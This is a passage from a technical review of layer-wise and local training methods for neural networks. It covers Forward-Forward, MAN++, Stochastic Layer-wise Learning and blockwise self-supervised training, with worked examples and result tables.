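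A score may have the correct sign but be close to zero. "Car" is a simple function of whether "wheel" and "window" apply, but it may not be a simple function of such weak scores. Further layers fix this by strengthening the scores. The proof shows that a layer can do about as well as replacing each score x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. Repeating this takes a score of 0.2 to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995. Once the scores for one level are close to +1 or −1, the network can learn the next level of labels.

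If the polynomials have a fixed degree, the required number of examples, network size and training time are all polynomial in the number of labels, the number of inputs, the size of the polynomials' coefficients and one over the target error. The exponents and constants are large. With a million examples, the theorem requires more than 510 layers per level of the hierarchy even in its most favourable case. However, it covers targets as deep as any circuit of polynomial size, whereas earlier guarantees for gradient training covered only depths that grow logarithmically.

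The paper calls this supervision extremely strong, since ordinary datasets usually give one label per example. It is still an open question whether gradient training succeeds with only that one label. The paper argues that people may supply such a hierarchy when they label data in great detail. It models a teacher's brain as a layered circuit and each label as a majority vote over k randomly chosen units at one depth. A suitable hierarchy then almost certainly exists if the number of labels per depth is well above k² times the circuit's width times the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For votes of three units in a circuit 100 units wide, with all binary inputs allowed, that product is about 62,000.

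### A partly proved advantage over shallow methods

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) chose a target for which the limits of shallow methods are better understood. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the d^ε hidden features are random quadratic functions of them. A quadratic combination of these features gives a single number, and the label is a function g of that number.

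If g is the identity function, the label is a polynomial of degree 4 in the inputs. Kernel methods then need about d⁴ examples, because they can't exploit the polynomial's structure. A layered method has to find d^ε features with about d²/2 coefficients each, so judging by the number of unknowns, about d^(2+ε) examples should be enough. With 100 inputs and 10 hidden features (ε = ½), that is about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

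Their method, which doesn't use gradient descent, first measures how strongly products of pairs of quadratic terms correlate with the label, and keeps the few directions in which the correlation stands out. It then does the same with the features it has found. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs and ε = ½, the error dropped when the number of examples was near the predicted d^2.5.

The November 2026 version proves only parts of this, for ε between 0 and ⅓. With well over d^(2+ε) examples, the measured correlations are accurate along the true hidden features. With well over d^(2ε) examples, the second stage works if it receives the true features. Tabanelli and colleagues only conjecture that the first stage finds those features, so the advantage over kernel methods isn't fully proved.

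The theorems also assume that the label is correlated with the hidden number. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of g(z)·z must not be zero. This excludes g(z) = z², for example.

### Do real data meet the conditions?

Even end-to-end training needs the label to correlate with the lower-level parts. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed this correlation from their grammars, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, proved a related limit for functions built by composing nonlinear functions of separate, independent inputs. Small random changes to the input can make the output of these functions unpredictable, which limits how efficiently a broad class of algorithms can learn them when the labels follow the function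 only approximately. Ren and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this limit because they assume that the labels follow the grammar exactly.

Real image labels seem to correlate with simple features, since even Belilovsky and colleagues' network with one hidden layer did far better than guessing on ImageNet. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific test in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. They approximate layer-wise gradient descent from very small starting weights with a procedure that works on pairs of features. At each layer, it multiplies the label by every pair, averages over the data, and keeps the combinations of features for which these averages are largest in absolute value.

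In the three-bit example, with the bits and the label coded as ±1, the average is −1 for the pair x₁, x₂ and 0 for the other pairs. The procedure therefore finds x₁ and x₂, which the linear head did not use. A feature can be learned once the sample is large enough for the feature's correlation with the label to exceed the noise.

Dandi and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. With little data and few training steps, the procedure did better than layer-wise gradient descent, and individual features appeared near the predicted sample sizes. These results are good evidence that labels reveal lower-level features in real images, but the experiment doesn't test whether the signal is clean.

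Cagnetta and colleagues also compared their formula with real data. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, it gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need on CIFAR-10. This is weak support for the formula, because the range is wide and they chose plausible numbers of levels and rules without measuring them.

Photographs are less likely to provide such a clean signal. In the grammar, the bits in a group depend on the rest of the example only through the symbol that generated them. In a photograph, neighbouring patches share lighting and texture, and it may take the surroundings to tell whether a brown patch is fur or wood. Ren and colleagues also build the grammar's grouping into their network, but objects in photographs don't come in fixed groups of pixels.

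Allen-Zhu and Li's freezing experiment on CIFAR-100 also suggests that the labels did not give the lower layers a clean signal. If they had, training those layers together with later ones should have made much less difference, although overfitting could explain part of the difference.

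## Image classifiers whose blocks learn alone or with help from their neighbours

Photographs probably give lower layers a less clean signal than the grammars do, so it may matter how much information each block gets about the rest of the network. This varies widely between image classification methods. In Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, a layer gets only the output of the layer below, while in MAN++ each block's auxiliary head also contains weights from the next block. MAN++ slightly outperforms end-to-end training on ImageNet when the network is split into four blocks, but methods that train every layer separately still do worse than end-to-end training.

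### Forward-Forward

Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and trains each layer to tell real examples from false ones. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes making these examples by replacing the first pixels of an image with a code for a label, which for ten classes is nine 0s and a single 1. The image is a positive (real) input if the label is correct and a negative (false) input if it is wrong.

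A layer's score for an input is its goodness, the sum of the squares of its outputs. Training pushes the goodness above a threshold θ for positive inputs and below it for negative ones by lowering

ln(1 + e^(θ − g₊)) + ln(1 + e^(g₋ − θ))

where g₊ and g₋ are the two scores. Suppose θ is 3 and a layer with two units outputs (2, 1) for a positive input and (1, 1) for a negative one. The scores are 5 and 2, and the loss is 0.127 + 0.313 = 0.440 nats.

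To classify a new image, the network runs once with each possible label written into the pixels, adds up the goodness of its layers for each run, and picks the label with the highest total. This takes 10 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 for an ImageNet image.

The network divides each layer's output by its length before passing it to the next layer. Otherwise the next layer could copy its input, get the same scores and satisfy its own loss without learning anything. In the example, the outputs become (0.89, 0.45) and (0.71, 0.71), which both have a goodness of 1, so the next layer can separate them only by direction.

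This step can also cause information collapse. If the negative input had produced (1, 0.5), the first layer would have separated the two inputs, with scores of 5 and 1.25. But the division turns both outputs into (0.89, 0.45), so no later layer could tell them apart. *Mono-Forward* (2025) tested whether this explains the algorithm's poor accuracy, using a version that compared each correct label with all the wrong ones and sent errors back through the whole network. Even without the normalisation, this version was less accurate than ordinary backpropagation, so at least part of the gap comes from the Forward-Forward objective, not from training the layers separately.

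*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the forward-forward method as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Goodness is therefore an auxiliary head with no trainable weights, which makes it less flexible than even a linear head. According to *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026), nobody had derived either the sum of squares or the normalisation from a model of the activations. That paper starts from the best way for a layer to decide whether its input is positive, and derives a modified goodness from a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the activations are for positive inputs than for negative ones).

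### Class scores instead of goodness

Several later versions drop the negative inputs and have every layer classify the image directly. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) gives each class one or more prototypes, which are vectors of length 1 with learned directions. A layer's score for a class depends on how closely its normalised output matches that class's prototypes. The local loss raises the correct class's score above the others, and the network classifies an image in one pass. *Mono-Forward* also uses a single pass and computes class scores from each layer's output.

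The hyperspherical paper lists these accuracies for convolutional networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward with negative inputs | 68.60% | 38.20% |
| Mono-Forward | 82.39% | 54.77% |
| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | 83.08% | 54.34% |
| End to end | 84.37% | 55.16% |

The two methods that use class scores come within about two points of end-to-end training, while the method that uses negative inputs trails it by more than 15. These results come from different papers, so the networks may differ.

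These newer methods have also become very similar to older layer-wise training with linear heads. On ImageNet, Hyperspherical Forward-Forward reached only 25.70% accuracy with a VGG-16 network, compared with 71.59% for backpropagation. Belilovsky and colleagues had reached 58.1% with linear heads in 2019, although on a different and wider network.

### How far Forward-Forward scales

Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built a stronger version of Forward-Forward to test the algorithm's limits. Each convolutional layer squares its activations, averages them over regions of the image, and turns the averages into class scores using fixed random weights. The local loss is cross-entropy, so this version needs no negative inputs either. Each layer also learns a temperature, a number that scales its scores.

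Chen measured how much information a single goodness number contains about the label. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits. In a trained network, a layer's goodness contained about 0.24 bits on average, while the regional averages contained at least 1.1 to 2.5 bits, depending on the layer.

On CIFAR-10, a network with seven convolutional layers reached 91.8% accuracy when Chen added up the class scores of all the layers, and 91.33% with a classifier trained on the features of several layers. The same layers trained end to end, with a head on each, reached 93.73%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 67.28% against 73.21% for end-to-end training. A second random starting point gave almost the same gaps.

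The end-to-end network also used a different loss and learned its heads, so the stop-gradient may not account for the whole gap. The upper layers of Chen's network added little: on CIFAR-10, the seven layers' own accuracies were 43.5%, 77.6%, 85.1%, 88.7%, 91.2%, 91.3% and 91.0%.

Chen then trained a VGG-11 network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels, and it reached 49.4% accuracy. The paper compares this with more than 75% for backpropagation, but that figure is for a ResNet-50, a deeper and better architecture. Chen's settings may also have suited VGG-11 badly, because they were chosen for the smaller network. With the same settings, VGG-11 reached only 84.36% on CIFAR-10, although an earlier Forward-Forward variant had reached 90.62% with that architecture. The result is evidence that the method falls far behind backpropagation on bigger images, but it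 doesn't measure the gap precisely.

The paper's title refers to tests on artificial data. Chen used a random network to label 20,000 training examples of 50 numbers each, then trained layer-wise and end-to-end networks to reproduce the labels. The layer-wise network was 0.23 points behind the end-to-end network with 5 classes, but 0.84 points ahead with 10 and 2.00 points ahead with 50. On real images, the layer-wise network fell further behind as the number of classes grew.

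Chen suggests that adding classes in the artificial task mainly adds outputs, whereas in photographs it also requires finer distinctions. To test this, Chen trained both kinds of network on the same CIFAR-100 images, labelled with either 20 broad categories or all 100 classes. After 50 passes over the data, the gap was 7.99 points with the broad categories and 11.35 with the fine ones. But neither network had finished learning by then, and after 400 passes the gap with fine labels was 5.93 points, so it may not stay wider than the gap with broad labels.

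Overfitting probably also helps explain the artificial results. With 30 classes, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 30.5 points for the end-to-end network and by 17.5 for the layer-wise one. A network that is less able to memorise examples has an advantage on such a small dataset.

### Memory under a fair comparison

Chen also questioned the usual claim that local training saves memory. The test used VGG-11 with images of 224 × 224 pixels on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. Every method processed 128 images per update:

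| Method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| End to end, all 128 images at once | 8.18 GB | 14 |
| End to end, two groups of 64 | 4.18 GB | 157 |
| End to end, recomputing activations | 6.35 GB | 92 |
| Chen's layer-wise method, all 128 at once | 7.90 GB | 138 |

The first row is slow because the network didn't fit on the processor and spilled into the computer's main memory. The second row uses gradient accumulation, in which the processor handles the images in groups and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The third row uses checkpointing, which discards some activations and recomputes them during the backward pass.

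A layer-wise method could also split its images into groups, which should reduce its memory in the same way, so the test doesn't show that local training needs more memory than backpropagation. It does show that comparing local training with plain backpropagation overstates the memory benefit, because standard techniques already provide much of the saving. Local training may still have an advantage when a model is spread over several processors, which Chen didn't test.

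### MAN++: weights from the next block

Forward-Forward gives a layer no information about how later layers will use its output. In *MAN++*, every block except the last gets some of this information from an extra layer placed between the block and its usual auxiliary head. This extra layer imitates the start of the next block.

Write γₖ for the weights of the imitation layer after block k, and φₖ₊₁ for the weights of the real first layer of block k+1. One update goes as follows:

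1. Block k computes its output, and the imitation layer and head predict the label from it.
2. The gradient of this local loss updates block k. No gradient arrives from block k+1.
3. The same gradient updates the imitation layer, together with a learnable bias that corrects its output. The size of this step is multiplied by 2 − sₖ, where sₖ is a learnable scale.
4. The imitation layer then moves towards the real one:

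γₖ ← sₖ [αγₖ + (1 − α)φₖ₊₁]

The expression in brackets is an exponential moving average, and α controls how slowly it changes. With α = 0.9 and sₖ = 1, and ignoring the gradient steps, a weight of 1.0 in the imitation layer becomes 1.1 after one update and about 1.65 after ten if the matching weight in the real layer stays at 2.0. Lowering sₖ gives the gradient more influence relative to the copied weights.

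The paper explains that the bias and scale are there because blocks learn different features, and an average can't adapt to the difference because it doesn't use a gradient. The features may also differ because the next block's first layer prepares them for the layers after it, while the imitation layer prepares them for a small head that predicts the label almost immediately.

Removing the parts one at a time shows what each contributes. The figures are test errors, for a network with 16 blocks on CIFAR-10 and one with four on ImageNet:

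| Added to the usual head | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.08% | 22.81% |
| Moving average | 11.07% | 22.09% |
| Moving average and bias | 9.11% | 21.73% |
| Moving average, bias and scale | 8.75% | 21.66% |
| End to end | 6.37% | 22.03% |

The method works with different local losses. The results in the CIFAR-10 column build on the decoupled greedy learning of Belilovsky and colleagues, and those in the ImageNet column build on InfoPro.

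These figures don't separate the neighbour's weights from the extra layer. Adding the moving average also makes the head deeper, and deeper heads help even without any weights from other blocks. Ma, Wu and colleagues, whose heads copy only the design of later layers, did better on the same CIFAR-10 networks:

| Method | ResNet-32, 16 blocks | ResNet-110, 55 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| InfoPro | 12.93% | 13.22% |
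| InfoPro with MAN++ | 8.25% | 8.67% |
| Ma, Wu and colleagues, heads of up to six layers | 6.53% | 6.04% |

End-to-end training gave similar results in both papers, about 6.3% for ResNet-32 and 5.4% for ResNet-110. *MAN++* points out that such large heads slow down training and save less memory, and it adds just one layer to its own heads. A fair test of the moving average would compare it with an extra layer of the same size that learns only from the gradient.

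### MAN++ on larger images and other tasks

On ImageNet, MAN++ did slightly better than end-to-end training when it split the networks into only a few blocks. With four blocks, its error was 21.28% against 21.60% for ResNet-152, and 20.16% against 20.64% for ResNeXt-101. Two blocks gave lower errors still. MAN++ also matched end-to-end training on vision transformers, with an error of 38.90% against 39.18% for the largest model. This is weaker evidence, because the largest transformer did worse than the smallest, which suggests that even the end-to-end models were poorly trained.

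With MAN++, a VGG-13 network cut into ten blocks had an error of 30.93%, compared with 35.60% without it and 28.41% when trained end to end. Some of that improvement may come from better training settings. Belilovsky and colleagues reported the same 35.60% for this network in 2021, when their end-to-end version had an error of 33.4%. If the figure comes from that earlier work, it isn't directly comparable with the newer end-to-end baseline.

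MAN++ also worked on tasks other than classification. For object detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the researchers trained networks of five depths, each with and without ImageNet pretraining. MAN++ raised the standard accuracy measure by 0.2 to 0.9 points in nine of the ten comparisons and lowered it by 0.6 in the other. On Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, MAN++ raised the best network's score for the overlap between predicted and true regions from 75.53% to 76.77%, whereas InfoPro alone lowered it to 71.28%.

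MAN++ used 27% to 74% less memory than plain end-to-end training in the classification and detection tests. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, peak memory fell from 26.29 to 14.04 GB. Savings were much smaller on Cityscapes with two blocks, at 17.8% for one network. The baseline in these comparisons is plain backpropagation, so Chen's objection applies to them too.

The extra heads make training slower on one processor. One pass over ImageNet with ResNet-101 took 2,726 seconds instead of 2,242, or 22% longer. With four processors, each holding one block, the pass took 726 seconds, compared with 795 seconds for end-to-end training with a copy of the whole network on every processor.

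The paper also gives a bound on how far MAN++ can fall short of the best network. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of blocks grows, but on ResNet-110 the measured error with InfoPro and MAN++ rose from 7.75% with 32 blocks to 8.67% with 55. The gap should vanish with a single block, because the method is then just end-to-end training.

### Other ways to help a block

*MAN++* describes a related method, MLAAN, which also puts part of the structure and weights of later layers into the heads. In addition, it groups neighbouring blocks so that some of them share weights. Weights that belong to two groups can receive gradients from more than one local loss, so the blocks are less isolated from each other.

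Other methods pass context forward, as Yu and colleagues did by giving every block the original image. This does not train the earlier blocks to learn better features. Copying later layers into an earlier block's head passes information backward, because it changes the loss that trains that block. Neither method gives a block the error signal it would get from backpropagation.

### Stochastic Layer-wise Learning

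*Stochastic Layer-wise Learning* (2025) tries to derive the local losses from the objective of the whole network. It treats the layers' activations as hidden variables, as in deep belief nets, but models the label y given the image x. For any rule q for guessing the activations, the log-probability of the label is at least

E = 𝔼[log p(y | h_L)] − (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_L)

Here 𝔼 is the average under q and h_L is the output of the last layer. KLᵢ measures how much the distribution of layer i's output changes when the rule for guessing it may also use the label. This is called an evidence lower bound, and it is the same kind of bound as F for deep belief nets. The method gives each layer its own version:

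Eᵢ = 𝔼[log p(y | hᵢ)] − KLᵢ

Layer i should therefore predict the label well while keeping its own KL term small.

A theorem in an earlier version of the paper, which called the method Stochastic Variational Propagation, states that the average of these layer objectives is never above E. The proof is mistaken because it divides only the prediction terms by the number of layers, whereas averaging also divides the KL terms. If two layers each have a prediction term of −0.5 and a KL term of 0.2, then E is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, but each layer's objective is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, so their average is above E.

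The sum of the layer objectives, −1.4 in the example, does give a lower bound on E, because it contains the same KL terms and adds the earlier layers' log-probabilities of the label, which can't be positive. But this doesn't mean that training each layer on its own term will produce a good network. As with deep belief nets, the network that maximizes the bound may not be the one that maximizes the objective.

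The proof also assumes that information flows from the image through the layers to the label, so that later layers are at least as informative about the label as earlier ones. That is true of labels that the network itself generates. For the real labels, the data-processing inequality implies that later layers are at most as informative as earlier ones, so the assumption rules out information collapse.

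Several approximations separate the derivation from the algorithm:

- Each layer depends only on the one before it, which isn't true of networks with skip links.
- Ordinary activations replace the probability distributions over activations, with optional random dropout to add some noise.
- A fixed random matrix projects the activations onto a different set of numbers, so there is no learned head. Such projections approximately preserve the distances between examples if they are large enough.
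- A simpler comparison replaces the KL term, which is too hard to compute.

For that comparison, the current version uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets of class probabilities. It multiplies each pair of matching probabilities, takes the square roots and adds them up. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) it is 0.73 + 0.20 = 0.93, and for identical sets it is 1. The earlier version penalised the squared differences between two tables of similarities between the images in a batch, one from the current layer's projection and one from the previous layer's.

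In that version, each layer receives its input with the gradient stopped, computes its projection, and adds the penalty to its prediction loss. The only extra information the layer gets is the previous layer's projection. The penalty discourages abrupt changes from one layer to the next and may help to preserve information, but it doesn't indicate what later layers need.

The current abstract describes the results as matching backpropagation on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. The earlier version's results were more mixed:

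| Network and dataset | Layer-wise | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 91.36% | 91.58% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 67.12% | 68.7% |
| VGG-11, Tiny-ImageNet | 42.48% | 60.80% |
| Vision transformer in 7 blocks, CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 75.24% |
| Vision transformer in 3 blocks, ImageNet | 72.43% | 79.4% |
| Vision transformer in 12 blocks, ImageNet | 59.62% | 79.4% |

The gap for VGG-11 grew with the number of classes, as in Chen's experiments. The paper suggests this happens because the random projection becomes a bottleneck and the early layers learn from the labels too soon. Memory use on ImageNet fell from 20.70 GB to 6.54 GB with three blocks and 4.30 GB with twelve, but going from three blocks to twelve lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. Another local method, also with three blocks, reached 78.65% but needed 11.73 GB.

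### Which of these methods are layer-wise

Forward-Forward and Chen's convolutional network are both layer-wise. Chen's fully connected network, which Chen calls a hybrid, is not, because it adds a classifier whose error signal updates the layers' weights. Its 63.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a result of purely layer-wise training. Forward-Forward alone reached only 16–17% in the same set of experiments.

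Stochastic Layer-wise Learning is also layer-wise, and its extra information travels only forward, so a processor that holds one block never has to wait for a later one. Its random projections add computation, especially in convolutional networks, where the paper found smaller memory savings than in fully connected networks.

MAN++ is also layer-wise, but its blocks are not independent. Each block's head uses weights from the next block, so the next block's loss indirectly affects the earlier block's gradient. A processor must also fetch the first layer of the block on the next processor, so data no longer travels only forward. Decoupled greedy learning doesn't need this transfer, and in the asynchronous form that Belilovsky and colleagues describe, a block can even update without waiting for earlier blocks. MAN++ gives up some of that independence for accuracy, though it sends back one layer's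 weights rather than an error signal for every image.

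## Learning without labels: wide layers narrow the gap

Each block of the image classifiers in the previous section learned from labels, which can cause information collapse. Self-supervised learning instead gives the network a task built from the data alone, such as recognising that two distorted copies come from the same photograph. Since 2019, researchers have used such tasks as local losses and usually come within a few points of end-to-end training. Mansur and Zylberberg report in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (October 2026) that very wide layers narrow the gap further. In their widest network, layer-wise training finished ahead, though partly because the end-to-end results got worse late in training.

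### The Barlow Twins loss

A common method makes two distorted versions of each image, called views, through random cropping, colour changes and blurring. These distortions rarely change what the image shows, so the network should produce the same output for both views. But a network that produced the same output for every image would also meet this requirement, so the loss needs a second part to prevent this.

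Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevent this by also requiring the outputs to differ from one another. Let zᴬ(b, i) be output number i for the first view of image b, and zᴮ(b, i) the same output for the second view, both with their average over the batch subtracted. The correlation between output i in one view and output j in the other is

Cᵢⱼ = Σ_b zᴬ(b, i) zᴮ(b, j) / √( Σ_b zᴬ(b, i)² · Σ_b zᴮ(b, j)² )

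and the loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term is lowest when every output agrees across the two views. The second is lowest when different outputs are uncorrelated, which discourages redundancy. If there are two outputs, each with a correlation of 0.9 with itself across the views and 0.5 with the other, the first term is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the second is λ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5λ. In practice λ is small because there are many more pairs than outputs. With 8,192 outputs, the second sum has about 67 million entries.

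Both terms of the loss are necessary. Zbontar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels, froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representation. The classifier reached 71.4% accuracy with the full loss, 57.3% with only the first term and 0.1%, the level of guessing, with only the second. The loss applies to the output of a projector, a small extra network discarded after training, rather than to the representation itself. In layer-wise training, each block has its own projector in place of the auxiliary head.

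In the three-bit example, this loss does not favor the misleading bit x₃. If the distortions leave the bits intact, any two of them are uncorrelated, so a layer that can pass on only two bits reaches zero loss with any pair and may still drop one that matters. A layer with three outputs reaches zero only if it passes on all three, because repeating a bit adds 2λ to the loss. The loss with a linear head had no such penalty, so it did not push the layer to use its extra outputs.

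### From Greedy InfoMax to ImageNet

Greedy InfoMax, the method in *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019), trained blocks separately on another self-supervised task. It cut each image into 49 overlapping patches. Each block had to identify which patch came from further down the same image, among others drawn at random from the batch. The block's loss was the negative logarithm of the correct patch's share of the total score. If the correct patch scores 8 and all the others together score 2, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. To do well, a block has to keep features that nearby patches share, such as the object or the lighting.

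They split a ResNet-50 into three blocks and tested it on STL-10, a set of photographs with few labels and many unlabelled images. They also trained a smaller network on recorded speech, which had to identify either the speaker or the speech sound:

| Task and loss | End to end | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, self-supervised | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| STL-10, supervised | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Speakers, self-supervised | 99.6% | 99.4% |
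| Speakers, supervised | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Speech sounds, self-supervised | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| Speech sounds, supervised | 77.7% | 73.4% |

The lead on STL-10 may be noise, since the end-to-end result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. On speech sounds, separate training reduced accuracy with either loss. Training the blocks one after another instead of simultaneously reduced STL-10 accuracy to 79.8%, and the later blocks overfitted more. Löwe and colleagues tentatively suggest that noisy inputs from lower blocks that are still training prevent overfitting, and Wang and colleagues later suggested the same for InfoPro.

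The gap was larger on ImageNet. *LoCo* (2020) reports that applying Greedy InfoMax to SimCLR, another self-supervised method, lowered top-1 accuracy by about 5 points. *LoCo* recovered the lost accuracy, and slightly more, by letting neighbouring blocks overlap. Error signals then cross from one block to the next, so the method is no longer layer-wise.

In *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* (2023), Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into four separate blocks and trained them simultaneously on ImageNet, each with its own Barlow Twins loss. A linear classifier on the frozen network reached 70.48% accuracy, against 71.57% for end-to-end training with the same loss. Blockwise training also came close to end-to-end training with two other self-supervised losses.

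Two changes to the basic method account for part of this result. The first block has only 256 feature maps, and expanding each block's output to 2,048 before the projector raised accuracy from 68.84% to 70.15%. The other change was adding random noise to the input of every block.

Most of the remaining difficulty was in the first block. In a simpler version without these changes, sequential training reached 67.12% accuracy. When Siddiqui and colleagues used a first block trained end to end and trained only the other three sequentially, accuracy rose to 70.07%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Merging the first two blocks had a similar effect in simultaneous training.

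They also found that changes that made the early blocks better at classification tended to make the finished network worse. Supervised local losses, which seem to cause information collapse, had this effect, as did some ways of preparing a block's output for the projector. Self-supervised losses reduce this problem but don't remove it. Siddiqui and colleagues expected the gap to widen if they cut the network into more blocks, and concluded that their method wouldn't work for single layers.

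### Widening the layers

Mansur and Zylberberg trained single layers with the Barlow Twins loss. They reasoned that a layer learning without help from later layers might do better with more capacity, because it could keep more of what those layers need. Their networks had four or eight convolutional layers and no skip links. At the base width, the four-layer network had 32, 64, 128 and 256 feature maps. They scaled the widths by factors from 0.25 to 32, or up to 16 for the eight-layer network.

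Each network was trained for 1,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. End-to-end training updated the whole network on every pass. Layer-wise training worked on one layer at a time, with 250 passes for each of four layers or 125 for each of eight, and used a new projector for each layer. Mansur and Zylberberg chose the learning rate, the projector size and λ to suit end-to-end training, which puts layer-wise training at a disadvantage.

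They judged the representations with a nearest-neighbour probe, which needs no further training. For each test image, the probe finds the 200 training images with the most similar representations and predicts their most common label. For the four-layer network, they list these accuracies at the end of training:

| Width | End to end | Layer-wise | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 55.37% | 50.40% | 4.97 |
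| 0.5× | 61.70% | 56.95% | 4.75 |
| 1× | 67.69% | 63.60% | 4.09 |
| 2× | 72.11% | 67.70% | 4.41 |
| 4× | 75.85% | 71.98% | 3.87 |
| 8× | 77.32% | 75.37% | 1.95 |
| 16× | 77.83% | 77.03% | 0.80 |
| 32× | 75.39% | 78.29% | −2.90 |

Over three random starting points, widening the network from 1× to 32× added an average of 14.76 points for layer-wise training and 7.97 for end-to-end training, slightly more than the table implies. Layer-wise training was ahead at 32× in all three runs. In the eight-layer network, widening from 1× to 16× added 12.01 points for layer-wise training and only 0.07 for end-to-end training, which left the two almost level.

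The gap stayed between about 4 and 5 points up to 4× width, and closed only once end-to-end training had nearly stopped improving. Multiplying every layer's width by 32 also multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000, from 0.39 million to 396 million. The last layer holds three-quarters of them, so layer-wise training would save less memory in such a network than in one with layers of equal size.

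### Why the widest layer-wise network finished ahead

Part of the layer-wise lead comes from a late decline in end-to-end training. In one run at 32×, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and then fell to 75.39%, while the layer-wise network reached 78.29% and stayed near it. Comparing each network at its best shrinks the lead in this run from 2.9 points to 0.9, and the two methods are nearly level when averaged over the runs. In the widest eight-layer networks, the best end-to-end result was still ahead of the best layer-wise one.

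Finding the best moment to stop training requires labelled images, so this remedy doesn't suit learning without labels. Gradually lowering the learning rate to zero is easier. With that change, end-to-end training finished at 77.08% at 32×, still 1.2 points behind layer-wise training, which kept a constant rate.

At 32×, the end-to-end network reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than the layer-wise one but classified less accurately, so the training loss doesn't explain the layer-wise network's lead. The eight-layer networks at 16× had nearly the same accuracy despite quite different losses. At smaller widths, a lower loss generally went with higher accuracy, except at the lowest losses.

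The layer-wise network still had a higher output loss than the one trained end to end, so width had not made its lower layers optimal for that loss. The accuracy gap closed because further reductions in the loss no longer improved classification.

To look for an explanation, Mansur and Zylberberg examined how the representations arrange the classes, using two measures from a theory of how well classifiers generalise. Both measures use the labels of the test images, although training used no labels.

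- **Signal–signal factorization** measures how evenly the differences between the class averages are spread over independent directions. The averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine independent directions. In this setting, the measure is 1 if they differ equally in all nine, and 1/9 if they differ in only one.
- **Signal–noise factorization** compares the differences between classes with the variation within each class along the same directions. It is high if, for example, the average cat and the average dog are far apart and individual cats vary little along the line between them.

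With end-to-end training, the first measure rose with width up to 4× and then fell, while the second levelled off after 16×. With layer-wise training, both kept rising with width and were higher than with end-to-end training at 16× and 32×. During end-to-end training at 32×, the two measures peaked after 160 and 220 passes respectively, shortly before accuracy did, and the first then fell steadily. In the layer-wise network, both rose with each added layer and ended above their peaks under end-to-end training.

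These measures describe the difference more than they explain it, because the measures and the probe both depend on how well the classes separate in the same test images. At 8×, layer-wise training already had the higher value on the first measure but still had lower accuracy, so that measure can't account for the lead by itself. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing earlier layers protects class structure that long end-to-end training degrades. Shorter training might also protect it, and each layer trained for only 250 passes, about as many as the end-to-end network took to reach its peak. Training every layer for 1,000 passes would help distinguish these explanations.

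### How far the width effect extends

Mansur and Zylberberg repeated the four-layer experiment with the SimCLR loss and, separately, on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, layer-wise training was again ahead at the greatest width. With SimCLR, the gap shrank from 2.37 points at 0.25× width to 0.32 at 32×, but end-to-end training stayed ahead. They didn't test networks with skip connections, deeper networks or supervised losses. Their best accuracies are about ten points below what Belilovsky and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with labels and linear heads.

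Width had the opposite effect in a study of video. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) cut a 12-layer transformer into four or six blocks. They hid 90% of each clip and trained every block, through its own decoder, to reconstruct the hidden parts. They trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from the frozen representations. The gap to end-to-end training was at most 2 points for the smaller model and at most 4 points for a model twice as wide.

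They suspect the cause is the decoder, which was the same size for both models and therefore a tighter bottleneck for the wider one. They also warn that their dataset was small and that the trend may not hold in general. In both models, the later blocks changed the representation very little and sometimes made it slightly worse, although the end-to-end network's results showed there was room to improve. When a block's input is already good enough for its own decoder, reorganising that input does little to reduce the block's loss.

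### Matching the task to the layer

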